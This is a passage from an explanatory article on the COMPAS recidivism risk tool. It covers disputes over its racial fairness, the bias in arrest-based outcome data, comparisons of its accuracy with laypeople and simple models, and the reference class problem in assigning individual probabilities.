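Rudin and colleagues call ProPublica's conclusion about race invalid for this reason, but their own evidence on race is less decisive. They subtracted the age curve from each person's raw score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race as an input. For the general score, leaving race out raised the typical error of a linear model from 0.562 to 0.572, and more flexible models gave similarly small differences. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly, apart from race's links with age and criminal history.

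But a small change in error can correspond to a noticeable racial gap in scores. Suppose half the defendants are Black and score 0.2 higher than otherwise similar defendants who are not. A model that ignores race would then be off by an extra 0.1 for everyone, which adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the mean squared error. Rudin and colleagues found a difference of about 0.011 (0.572² − 0.562²). A gap of 0.2 is as wide as the entire eighth decile in Northpointe's national norm group. The test cannot rule out a gap of that size, though it doesn't show that race itself affects the score, since many of the questionnaire answers were missing.

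The researchers also found that, after they removed the effect of age, the number of past charges and similar facts about criminal history predicted little of the remaining score. COMPAS may rely heavily on other answers, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage. The researchers could not check this because they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse.

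### Errors that nobody can check

Some people in the file had long or serious records and very low scores. One man with a history of cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery of a pregnant woman scored 1. According to Northpointe's manual, only age and age at first arrest can lower a violence score. Rudin and colleagues therefore argue that a low violence score for someone with a long record should be impossible unless staff entered information wrongly or left it out. They acknowledge that their own criminal history data could be wrong instead.

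They point out that even if each of the 137 answers on the COMPAS questionnaire had only a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 75 percent of people would have at least one wrong entry. The risk is smaller for any one score. The violence scale, for example, uses at most 26 of the questions, so at the same error rate up to about 23 percent of people would have a wrong entry that could affect it.

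Rudin and colleagues consider this a more urgent injustice than unequal error rates. They note that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, and that researchers disagree about which measure to use. A defendant whose score is based on a typing error has been wronged under any definition of fairness, and he may never find out if the formula is secret. A parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez release after a miscalculated COMPAS score, and he noticed the mistake on his form only afterward.

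Publishing the formula would make such errors easier to find, but would not stop people from making them. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple, open scoring system. The court released him, and he killed a bystander before his trial. Publishing the formula also would not settle whether the score is fair to Black defendants, but it would let both sides argue about the actual formula instead of a guess at it.

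### The company's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe answered in the same journal. Their main points appear in the rejoinder by Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. On age, they said that the researchers had mistaken a "clearly informal description" for a technical one. They wrote that the manual is for practitioners and that explaining how the company transforms its variables is beyond the manual's scope.

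Rudin and colleagues replied that the manual prints an equation, which a reporter or probation officer could easily take literally. Their argument is stronger, because Jackson and Mendoza did not defend the straight line, and their answer implies that the printed equation leaves out a step that changes the scores.

Jackson and Mendoza had a stronger argument about criminal history. They said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues redid the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between criminal history and the score, and they accepted that cleaner records might reveal it fully. Their earlier finding that criminal history hardly matters is therefore doubtful. Jackson and Mendoza also noticed that the models meant to exclude age still included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age. Rudin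 and colleagues answered that they had found no separate effect of that variable.

On secrecy, Jackson and Mendoza wrote that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring process. The rejoinder points out that the person being scored doesn't have this access. It also questions the need to guard the formula if COMPAS is only a logistic regression with a few transformed variables, as Jackson and Mendoza had described it. The dispute had narrowed by then, since the company was trying to make the model public under a patent.

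### Arrests are not offenses

The file records arrests, and police may catch a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in another. Correcting the file and publishing the formula would not solve this problem.

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 1,200 defendants, of whom 480 commit a new offense within two years. Police patrol North more heavily and catch 75 percent of those who reoffend there, but only 50 percent in South. To keep things simple, they never arrest an innocent person. A tool built from arrest records then rates more people in North as higher risk:

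| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Committed a new offense | 480 of 1,200 (40%) | 480 of 1,200 (40%) |
| Arrested | 360 of 1,200 (30%) | 240 of 1,200 (20%) |
| Rated higher risk: arrested | 270 of 600 (45%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Rated higher risk: committed an offense | 360 of 600 (60%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Rated low risk: arrested | 90 of 600 (15%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| Rated low risk: committed an offense | 120 of 600 (20%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

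An auditor using arrest records would see base rates of 30 percent in North and 20 percent in South, although the true rates are equal. The tool would appear to have predictive parity. If it stated risks of 45 percent for the higher-risk label and 15 percent for the lower-risk label, it would also pass a test of calibration within groups. But people labeled higher-risk actually offend at a rate of 90 percent in South and only 60 percent in North, so everyone in North looks riskier, relative to people in South, than they are.

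The auditor could not tell this from the file. Suppose instead that police catch half of those who reoffend in both districts, and that 720 people in North reoffend: 540 of the 600 rated higher risk and 180 of the 600 rated low risk. The arrest records would be the same, but people in North would in fact offend more often, and each label would mean the same thing in both districts. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor needs information about offenses that did not lead to arrest.

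Unequal policing can also affect the score itself, because COMPAS uses past arrests to predict new ones. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) quote Sandra Mayson on her time as a public defender in New Orleans. She learned little from seeing three past arrests on a Black man's record, because police arrested Black men for trivial things all the time, but three arrests on a white man's record suggested to her that he was really dangerous. If the same policing continues after people are scored, those who are heavily policed are more likely both to get a high score and to be arrested again, which makes the score look better at predicting crime than it is.

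### How large the distortion might be

One way to gauge the problem is to calculate how unequal policing would have to be to change a conclusion. In Barenstein's corrected data, the recorded reoffending rate is 43 percent for Black defendants and 30 percent for white defendants. Assuming no wrongful arrests, equal rates of actual reoffending would produce this gap if Black reoffenders were about 1.4 times as likely as white reoffenders to be arrested within two years.

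Northpointe's finding of predictive parity is more sensitive to unequal policing. Among defendants labeled higher risk, 55 percent of Black defendants and 49 percent of white defendants were rearrested. If Black reoffenders were more than about 12 percent likelier to be arrested than white reoffenders, whatever their score, then the Black defendants with this label actually reoffended less often than the white defendants, and the label overstated their relative risk. The gap in false negative rates would remain, because if arrest did not depend on score, the reoffenders whom police caught in each group would have the same mix of scores as those they missed. These calculations show how much unequal policing each conclusion can withstand, but not how much there was in Broward County.

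Researchers have tried at least three ways to address the limits of arrest data. Bao and colleagues describe how Fogliato and others recalculated a tool's performance under a range of assumed biases in arrests. Other researchers count only arrests for violent crime, reasoning that police have less discretion in those cases, but Fogliato and others found that arrest rates for violent offenses still vary with features of the offense, including race. A third approach is to ask people about crimes they committed without being caught, which makes measurements of violence and crime more accurate, but the Broward data doesn't include these self-reports.

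Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further, saying they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. They also say that reliable data exist only on arrests, not on who commits crimes. If so, the Broward records cannot show whether the rates are equal or different.

### A test dataset for other people's methods

These problems matter beyond COMPAS because computer scientists use ProPublica's file to test new fairness methods. A typical paper trains a model to predict the rearrests, applies an adjustment, and reports how much the racial gap shrank and how much accuracy fell. Using the same file as earlier papers makes the results easy to compare. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) lists the file among the three most common datasets in the field.

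Bao and colleagues, who include computer scientists and specialists in risk assessment, argue that this practice treats arrest records as an accurate measure of crime. A method that equalizes error rates for rearrest may not equalize them for actual reoffending, and a fairer prediction does not lead to a fairer decision if the judge ignores it. The researchers also list faults specific to the Broward data, including the unequal follow-up that Barenstein found and a two-year window that continues after the original case has closed, although a pretrial tool is supposed to predict what happens while the case is pending. The race column is unreliable too, since it treats Hispanic as a race and may depend on what an officer wrote down.

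*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's datasets, reports advice against using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) shows why researchers find that advice hard to follow. It accepts the criticisms but still uses the COMPAS data, "only as a technical comparison" with an earlier method tested on the same data. This use is defensible as long as nobody reads the results as advice to courts.

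The Broward data can also mislead researchers who use it only to test new methods. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* combined many models trained on the data instead of choosing one, and found gaps in false positive rates of only about 2 to 3 percentage points, far smaller than those reported in much of the literature. Some of the unfairness that researchers claim to remove with new methods may therefore come from the particular model they happened to train. This does not account for ProPublica's 21-point gap, which was measured on the scores defendants actually received.

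Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the data, and some repeat old mistakes. *The COMPAS case* (Rodà, 2025) uses it to teach students not to judge a tool by a single measure. The lesson is sound, but the paper's tables by race are ProPublica's uncorrected ones, so students learn that higher-risk labels were right for 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants who received them, when the corrected figures are 55 and 49 percent. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) call ProPublica's file the COMPAS "training dataset" and try to separate its bias from the bias the model adds. But Northpointe had built the model from other people's records before these defendants were scored.

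In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a new statistical test on the Broward data, a use that Bao and colleagues criticized. The test flags Black men under 25 because COMPAS predicts reoffending for them unusually often. The paper also reports a "systemic under-prediction" for white women, meaning that COMPAS predicts reoffending for them less often than for defendants overall. But women in the data reoffended less often than men, and COMPAS overstated their risk, as Corbett-Davies and Goel found.

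## How accurately reoffending can be predicted

Both sides of the fairness dispute mostly assumed that COMPAS predicts reoffending better than people can without it. Julia Dressel, then an undergraduate at Dartmouth College, and Hany Farid, a computer scientist there, tested this assumption on the Broward data and published the result in January 2018. Researchers have since disagreed about how far the result applies outside their experiment.

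### Online participants against COMPAS

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from ProPublica's file and wrote a short description of each defendant's sex, age, current charge and past offenses. They recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read 50 descriptions, predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each answer whether it was right. Twenty participants judged each defendant.

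On average, participants were right 62 percent of the time, slightly less often than COMPAS, which was right for 65.2 percent of the same defendants. The majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67 percent of the time. Telling another group of participants the defendants' race made almost no difference (66.5 percent). A formula the researchers fitted using only age and number of prior convictions was right 66.8 percent of the time. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* notes that several commentators have since cited the study to argue that risk tools are no more accurate than lay jurors.

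Besides disputing the number of inputs, equivant objected that the study had no independent validation sample. This is a fair objection to the two-input formula, which was fitted to data on other Broward defendants, while Northpointe had built COMPAS from records of a different group. The participants had a smaller advantage of the same kind, because they learned about Broward defendants from the feedback.

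*Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) tested the calibration of the crowd's predictions, which accuracy figures don't measure. It treated the share of participants who predicted that a defendant would reoffend as the crowd's probability for that defendant. The crowd was overconfident, with too many probabilities at or near 0 and 100 percent. Two statistical models using similar facts gave probabilities much closer to the observed rates. The test is a little hard on the participants, since nobody had asked them for a probability. Twenty people who read about the same long criminal record may all answer yes even if each thinks the chance is only 60 percent.

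Bansak also warned against relying on any one person, because individual participants' accuracy ranged from 38 to 80 percent. That range is weaker evidence than it seems, because each participant judged only 50 cases. Over that many cases, the accuracy of 400 equally skilled people would range from roughly 42 to 82 percent by luck alone.

### The same test with other base rates and no feedback

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy, because judges seldom learn what happens to the people they release and must find the relevant facts in long files. The researchers recruited 645 people from the same marketplace and collected 32,250 predictions. They asked for probabilities, paid a bonus for accuracy, and gave feedback to a random subset of participants.

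They also added three sets of cases. One used the same Broward defendants, but the outcome to predict was violent rearrest. The other two came from other states, where officials had used the LSI-R, a revised version of the Canadian Level of Service Inventory, to score people under supervision.

On the original task, Lin and colleagues got much the same result as Dressel and Farid. On violent rearrest, they did not:

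| Share of predictions that were right | Any rearrest | Violent rearrest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Predicting that nobody reoffends | 52% | 89% |

Most of the difference comes from the base rates, which were 48 percent for any rearrest and 11 percent for violent rearrest. Someone who overestimates risk will still be right fairly often if about half of all defendants reoffend, but will make many more mistakes if only 11 in 100 do. Participants without feedback were wrong about violent rearrest for 40 of every 100 defendants. At most 11 of those mistakes can have been failures to predict a violent rearrest, so the participants wrongly predicted violence for at least 29 defendants. Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told everyone the base rate, but only the participants who saw the outcomes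 lowered their estimates enough to become more accurate.

COMPAS's 89 percent accuracy is not impressive either, since a rule that never predicts violence is just as accurate. The figure also depends on counting only probabilities above 50 percent as predictions of violence, which is not how Broward officials saw the scores. With ProPublica's cutoff of 5, the violence score was correct for about 70 percent of defendants.

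Ranking defendants by risk is a better test of skill here because it does not depend on getting the base rate right. When the descriptions contained only a few facts, participants ranked defendants about as well as the statistical tools did. They fell behind when Lin and colleagues described ten risk factors from the LSI-R, such as employment and substance use. Among probationers in a southwestern state, the half that participants ranked riskiest included 58 percent of those who were later reincarcerated, compared with 50 percent expected from random sorting. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R included 74 percent, and the riskiest half according to the researchers' own regression included 80 percent. The extra facts improved the regression's ranking but barely changed the participants'.

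Dressel and Farid rejected the criticism of the feedback they gave participants, arguing in Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?* that judges and parole boards have years of experience that online participants lack. Their reply would be stronger if that experience included finding out who reoffended. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) side with the critics and call the participants' good performance a likely artifact of the design. But participants did only two points worse on the original task without feedback. They were probably helped more by the short list of relevant facts and the nearly even split between people who reoffended and people who didn't.

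Dressel also said that tools with an accuracy of 65 to 70 percent are not good enough for deciding whether to hold someone in jail for weeks before trial, an objection that the new experiment does not resolve. By then she was working for Recidiviz, the nonprofit whose prediction system Michigan planned to test in 2026.

### Similar accuracy from almost any method

Farič and Bratko (2025), in *Machine bias: new experiments with COMPAS data*, trained several models on the 6,150 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's file and compared them with the earlier results. The first three rows below come from Dressel and Farid, and the last three are new:

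| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate, Black and white | False negative rate, Black and white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of participants | 67.0% | 37% and 27% | 29% and 40% |
| COMPAS | 65.2% | 40% and 25% | 31% and 48% |
| Regression on age and priors | 66.8% | 46% and 25% | 22% and 46% |
| Regression on six facts | 67.2% | 29% and 15% | 37% and 62% |
| Regression on age and priors, new run | 66.5% | 31% and 17% | 35% and 61% |
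| Decision tree on age and priors | 66.8% | 35% and 20% | 31% and 51% |

Adding race to the six facts changed the accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. Every method wrongly flagged a larger share of Black than white defendants who did not reoffend, and missed a larger share of white than Black defendants who did. Chouldechova's identity explains much of this difference, given the groups' different base rates, though Farič and Bratko attribute it partly to "yet unexplained asymmetries" in the domain. The racial disparities in arrest and imprisonment that they cite may help explain why the base rates differ.

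The choice of model hardly matters here, but every method except COMPAS used much the same few facts. The results suggest that predictions of who will be rearrested can't be made much more accurate with those facts, but other facts might improve them.

Accuracy is also a crude measure. In Barenstein's corrected dataset, COMPAS was correct for roughly 66 percent of defendants, but predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for 64 percent, because 36 percent reoffended.

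### COMPAS and similar tools elsewhere

The Broward AUC of about 0.70 is typical of this kind of tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, in which the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. A 2022 review of nine tools used at sentencing found values from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. Smaller studies gave more extreme results, including one of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Very few of the studies checked calibration, so a court may know that a tool ranks people moderately well without knowing how often people with a given score reoffend.

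The most recent large validation, Severson's January 2026 report on the New Mexico jail, is still marked as a draft. It tests predictions of misconduct in custody, not reoffending after release. Severson analyzed 40,170 bookings of 18,916 people between April 2021 and December 2024. Staff recorded at least one infraction in 14.4 percent of the bookings.

Severson found an AUC of 0.585 using only three categories (minimum, medium and maximum security), and notes that the underlying scores would probably predict better. Staff recorded an infraction in 9.9 percent of minimum-security bookings, 16.6 percent of medium and 26.6 percent of maximum.

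Much of that difference reflects time in jail. Maximum-security bookings lasted 63 days on average and minimum-security bookings 22, so people in maximum security had longer to commit infractions. Their infraction rate per day in custody was only 1.17 times the rate in minimum security. The draft's discussion focuses on the nearly threefold higher misconduct rate for maximum-security bookings, which overstates what COMPAS adds.

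If the jail treated both medium and maximum security levels as predictions of misconduct, it would flag 72 percent of the bookings with an infraction. For each of these, it would also flag nearly five bookings without an infraction. Severson supports keeping COMPAS as one part of the jail's classification system, but notes that officers do not record every violation and that a person's security level may itself affect their behavior. The analysis compares results by age and sex but not by race.

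### What an AUC of 0.70 means for a decision

With an AUC of 0.70, COMPAS puts about 70 percent of pairs of reoffenders and non-reoffenders in the right order, but a judge sees only one defendant at a time. The consequences of using the score depend on where officials put the cutoff and how common reoffending is. In Broward County, with a cutoff of 5, COMPAS gave these results:

| | Reoffenders flagged | Reoffenders missed | Non-reoffenders flagged | Wrongly flagged per reoffender caught |
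|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new offense, ProPublica's file | 2,035 | 1,216 | 1,282 | 0.6 |
| Any new offense, corrected file | about 1,415 | about 840 | 1,282 | 0.9 |
| Violent offense | 389 | 347 | 1,597 | 4.1 |

In the corrected file, the county would wrongly flag almost one person for each reoffender it correctly flags, and would miss more than a third of the reoffenders. For violence, which is what most people fear when a court releases someone, it would wrongly flag about four people for each one it correctly flags, and would miss nearly half of the violent offenders.

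A stricter cutoff wrongly flags fewer people but misses more reoffenders. If the county flagged only scores of 8 to 10, it would wrongly flag about four people for every ten reoffenders it caught in ProPublica's original file, and it would miss most reoffenders, both Black and white.

Whether such results are acceptable depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Preventing one violent crime might justify four unnecessary offers of drug treatment, but four unnecessary jail terms are much harder to justify. A court cannot determine from an AUC which of these uses is reasonable, and 0.70 seems too low to support detention on the score alone.

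### Newer models and richer data

Machine learning has improved greatly since 2018, but published studies show small gains in predicting reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods. They suggest that complex models do best with data such as images or text, which contain intricate patterns, while a risk tool usually uses a short list of facts such as age and criminal history.

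*From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes a 2023 study of pretrial data from Florida and Kentucky. In that study, simple models, some short enough to fit on one page, matched complex ones and outperformed COMPAS. The models did not transfer well from one state to the other, so a county would need to retrain them on its own records. Training a tool on local data may therefore improve it more than using a more complex method would.

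*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) reports the highest accuracy figures among the recent results. Joshi trained four models on data from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department. The data include drug violations and behavior in prison, which ProPublica's file lacks. Accuracy ranged from 65.6 percent for logistic regression to 73.7 percent for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

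Most of this eight-point gain probably doesn't come from better machine learning. Linear discriminant analysis, an old method that usually performs much like logistic regression, reached 71.5 percent on the same data. The logistic regression was probably a poor fit, which would leave gradient boosting with an advantage of about two points. The figures are not directly comparable with Broward's, because the people and the base rate differ.

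Language models might also help by applying what they have learned about crime from vast amounts of text. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested this with defendants from a sentencing experiment. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini which defendants were more likely to reoffend and added its answers to a model that already used the recorded facts. The answers did not improve the model's predictions. GPT-4o mini had no information about the defendants that the original model lacked, and it relied mainly on past arrests and convictions, which did not predict reoffending in that group. It is also a small model from 2024, so the result is only weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

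### Why accuracy stops where it does

A better model cannot make up for facts that nobody recorded. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the regression ranked people better once it had the additional LSI-R factors, so at least some of the error in the simpler predictions came from missing information. But COMPAS has questionnaire answers about friends, work and drug use, and in Broward it still predicted no better than a model using only age and prior convictions.

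Research on other life outcomes suggests that even very detailed records may not improve predictions much. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used a long-running survey of American families to try to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to whether the school had ever suspended the child. They had over 15,000 pieces of information about each child and family, collected between birth and age 9, and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome.

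The measure of success was R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The median R² across outcomes was 0.03, and for 31 percent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Using a more complex model than a regression with a single input raised R² by a median of only 0.01. The most predictable outcomes included height, weight and whether the child's parents were married to each other.

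By this measure, reoffending is more predictable than most of the outcomes in the survey. R² is about 0.09 if the two COMPAS labels again stand for risks of 62 and 32 percent. The comparison is rough, because COMPAS predicts reoffending over two years, while the survey models predicted outcomes for growing children six years ahead. Cantrell and colleagues also used only 2,121 families, half of their sample, and larger datasets might give better results. They leave open whether newer methods, such as TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, would also improve the results.

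The kind of information may matter more than the amount. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sivak and others in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than large government registers did, mainly because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. A defendant could similarly be asked whether he intends to commit another crime, but he has an obvious reason to lie if his release depends on the answer.

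Errors in the data on reoffending also limit measured accuracy. Suppose 60 of 100 people commit a new crime, and police arrest 30 of those 60 and nobody else. A perfect forecast of who offends would flag all 60, but an auditor with only arrest records would count 30 of them as mistakes. The forecast would appear to be 70 percent accurate, with an AUC of 0.79. Some of the people COMPAS seems to have flagged wrongly may therefore have reoffended without being arrested, though the Broward data cannot show how many.

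Noisy records cannot fully explain low predictability, because some outcomes that are almost always recorded correctly are also hard to predict. According to N-IUSSP's *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, social and demographic characteristics poorly predict how long a person will live, even though official records of deaths are rarely wrong.

Events after the assessment also limit how accurately reoffending can be predicted. A defendant might lose his job, start a relationship or run into a police patrol months later, and no questionnaire could have recorded this on the day he was scored. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the participants' majority vote and COMPAS agreed on 69.2 percent of the defendants. Together with their accuracy figures, this implies that both misjudged 185 of the 1,000. Some of those people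 may have offended without being caught, some may have differed from the others in ways that nobody recorded, and some may have had good or bad luck. The data do not show which explanation applies to whom.

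## Whether a group's reoffending rate is one person's probability

Angwin and colleagues opened their 2016 ProPublica article with two people whose risk they thought COMPAS had gotten "exactly backward." Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman, and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter in a suburb of Fort Lauderdale and tried to ride them, but dropped them when a woman ran after them. The bicycle and scooter were worth $80. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man, had shoplifted tools worth $86.35. Borden had four juvenile misdemeanors on her record, while Prater had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

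### What one outcome can show

A forecaster who gives someone a 75 percent chance of reoffending expects one in four such people not to reoffend. If she does not, that doesn't prove the forecast wrong, as it would if he had said she was certain to reoffend. A COMPAS decile is not a probability, but a judge could attach one to it. In the analysis by Flores and colleagues, police rearrested 75 percent of Black defendants in the high band and 29 percent of white defendants in the low band. If those figures were the exact probabilities of rearrest for Borden and Prater, and neither outcome affected the other, there was a 7 percent chance (25 percent × 29 percent) that he would be rearrested and she would not.

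ProPublica's file has 2,174 Black defendants with higher-risk scores and 1,600 white defendants with low ones, which makes about 3.5 million possible pairs. In about 371,000 of them (11 percent), only the white defendant reoffended, as with Borden and Prater. In about 1.6 million (45 percent), only the Black defendant did, as the scores suggested. In the rest, both people reoffended or neither did. A journalist could therefore find many pairs like Borden and Prater, and a publicist for Northpointe could find even more that made the software look good.

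One outcome is still weak evidence. If one forecaster had given Borden a 75 percent chance of reoffending and another had given her 25 percent, the fact that she did not reoffend would favor the second by three to one. It would even more strongly favor a forecaster who had said 1 percent, but that would be no reason to trust his next forecast. To test a forecast of 75 percent, we need many people who received it. If the forecast is accurate, about 66 to 84 out of 100 of them should reoffend, and a count of 40 would discredit the forecaster.

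Many readers probably found the comparison shocking for a different reason, which is that Prater's record already looked much worse than Borden's when COMPAS scored them. That objection is to how the software weighs the facts, and it probably rated Borden higher because it gives heavy weight to youth. Whether a court should hold her age against her is a moral question that does not depend on whether she reoffended.

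### One woman, several rates

Suppose a judge in Broward County wants to know the chance that a woman whom COMPAS has rated high risk will reoffend within two years. ProPublica's analysis offers several figures:

| Group | Share who reoffended |
|---|---|
| All defendants | 45% |
| Defendants rated higher risk (5 to 10) | 61% |
| Women rated high risk (8 to 10) | 47.5% |
| Men rated high risk (8 to 10) | 61.2% |

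She belongs to the first three groups. If she is Black, as Borden is, she also belongs to the group of Black defendants rated higher risk, 63 percent of whom reoffended. These figures all describe real groups, but they cannot all be her probability of reoffending.

Some of the differences come from how ProPublica counted. The first two figures come from the file with too many reoffenders, while those for women and men are estimates that allow for people followed for less than two years. Better counting would still leave more than one figure, because women and men with the same score reoffended at different rates.

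Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) quotes the logician John Venn, who wrote in 1866 that any individual belongs to "an indefinite number of different classes of things." Each class may have its own rate, and we can't determine from the rates alone which one to use.

Picking the narrowest group favors 47.5 percent over 61 percent for the woman above, but it doesn't decide between women rated high risk and 18-year-olds rated high risk, because neither group contains the other. The judge could look only at 18-year-old women rated high risk, then narrow the group further by criminal record, job and neighborhood, but each step leaves fewer people. If the group has shrunk to 20 and 10 of them reoffended, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent.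 With enough detail, the group contains only the woman herself, whose outcome the judge is trying to predict.

Stern uses an example of six patients to show that good statistics may not determine a single grouping. In the example, three patients will have a heart attack and three will not. A doctor wants to divide them into a high-risk trio, in which two have attacks, and a low-risk trio, in which one does. There are nine ways to do this, all equally accurate. Each patient who will have an attack is in the high-risk trio in six of the nine divisions, and each of the others is in it in three. So every patient is high risk in some divisions and low risk in others.

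Stern describes a similar result from a comparison of two models that predict deaths in intensive care. The models performed about equally well on 11,320 patients, but their estimates of the chance of death differed by more than 20 percentage points for a fifth of the patients. The models used 12 and 13 risk factors and had only three in common, so their estimates for the same patient were based on different groups.

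### What the probability could mean

The problem would be easier if we knew what an individual's probability is. Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, goes through the main accounts of probability and asks what each could make of such a statement. Some treat probability as a fact about groups and others as a fact about single cases. Applied to the claim that a woman has a 60 percent chance of reoffending, they come out roughly like this:

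| Account | What the claim means | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Her next two years could go in many equally likely ways, and she reoffends in 60 percent of them | Nobody can list the equally likely ways |
| Enumerative | 60 percent of an actual group she belongs to reoffended | She belongs to many groups |
| Frequency | In an endless series of cases just like hers, the share would settle at 60 percent | No such series exists |
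| Metaphysical | If the whole world ran again and again, she would reoffend 60 percent of the time | We can observe only one world |
| Personal | The speaker would bet on it at those odds | Another speaker may prefer other odds |
| Propensity, or chance | She has a tendency of that strength | We can measure it only through frequencies |
| Logical | The evidence supports the prediction to that degree | There is no agreed way to calculate the degree |

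Dawid also considers the probabilities in statistical models, such as the regressions behind most risk tools. Many statisticians would say that only the frequencies a model implies for large groups mean anything, even though it assigns each person a number that looks like a claim about that person. Dawid finds it remarkable that they rarely discuss this.

People move between these meanings without noticing. Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent, and added that the risk is different for each woman. Dawid traces the figure to a genetic testing company's statement that people with a mutation in one of two genes have risks of "up to 87%" by age 70. Jolie was treating a rate among carriers as a fact about herself.

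### From the group to the person

According to Dawid, someone who defines probability as a long-run frequency can legitimately treat a group's reoffending rate as one member's probability if the people in the group are alike in every relevant respect. Defendants do not come close to meeting this condition, though tosses of one coin may.

Someone who treats probability as a personal betting rate only has to regard the members of the group as *exchangeable*, meaning that she would not change her bets if someone shuffled their names. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that such a person must expect the group's rate to settle at some value in the long run. If she learned that value and nothing else, she should adopt it as her probability for each member. This argument is the best justification for using a group rate for one person, and it allows for hidden differences between people.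 It fails once the judge learns something relevant that distinguishes the defendant from the rest of the group.

It can also justify several answers at once. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who fails 10 percent of his examinations and is about to take one in statistics, which 40 percent of students fail. His risk is 10 percent if we have no reason to distinguish this examination from his others, and 40 percent if we have no reason to distinguish him from other students. A sensible estimate would use both facts, since Karl seems to be a good student facing a hard examination, but there is no simple rule for combining them.

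Karl's failure rate over many attempts at the same examination may not reveal his probability of failing the first one. Suppose that each failure makes him less confident and each pass makes him more so. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one red ball for a pass and one green ball for a failure. After each draw, we put the ball back with another of the same color. The first draw is fifty-fifty, but the long-run share of failures could be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, depending on the luck of the early draws. Two students who started out identical could therefore have very different records, and an observer would think they had always been different.

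An arrest may make a person more likely to offend again, for example by causing him to lose his job. If so, his eventual rate of offending does not measure a risk that he had all along.

Dawid finds little evidence that the rates settle down as we add more facts, which would give everyone a "deep" risk based on all there is to know about them. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because the group of people who match on every fact shrinks to one person. A coin toss might become perfectly predictable if we knew enough about the thumb and the air. Likewise, if we knew everything about a person, their risk might be either 0 or 100 percent, which is not what a court means by "risk".

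### From forecasts back to groups

Dawid then turns the problem around. Instead of deriving a person's probability from a group, he lets a forecaster state a probability for each person by any method, and checks the forecasts against what happens. The checks become steadily more demanding. For a weather forecaster they are:

- The average forecast should match the share of days on which it rains.
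- It should rain on 30 percent of the days when the forecast was 30 percent, and so on for every other figure.
- The forecasts should match the outcomes on any set of days chosen in advance, such as every second day.
- They should also match on days picked out with the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

If rain falls exactly every other day, a forecaster who always says 50 percent passes the first two tests but fails the third, while one who is always right passes them all. Dawid proved that if two forecasters have the same information and both pass every test of the fourth kind, their forecasts must become nearly identical in the long run. Group outcomes can therefore almost determine the forecasts for individuals, without any assumption that the individuals are alike.

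The result depends on what the forecasters know. If a judge knows only that COMPAS rated a defendant higher risk, the right forecast is the rate for everyone with that label. A judge who also knows the defendant's sex should give one figure for women and another for men. The first judge has made no mistake, because the broad figure is an average of the narrower ones. But Dawid thinks anyone with the extra information should use it.

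The most useful answer to the question about the high-risk woman seems to be that 61 percent and 47.5 percent are her probabilities of reoffending given different information. A judge who can see that she is a woman has no good reason to use the 61 percent figure.

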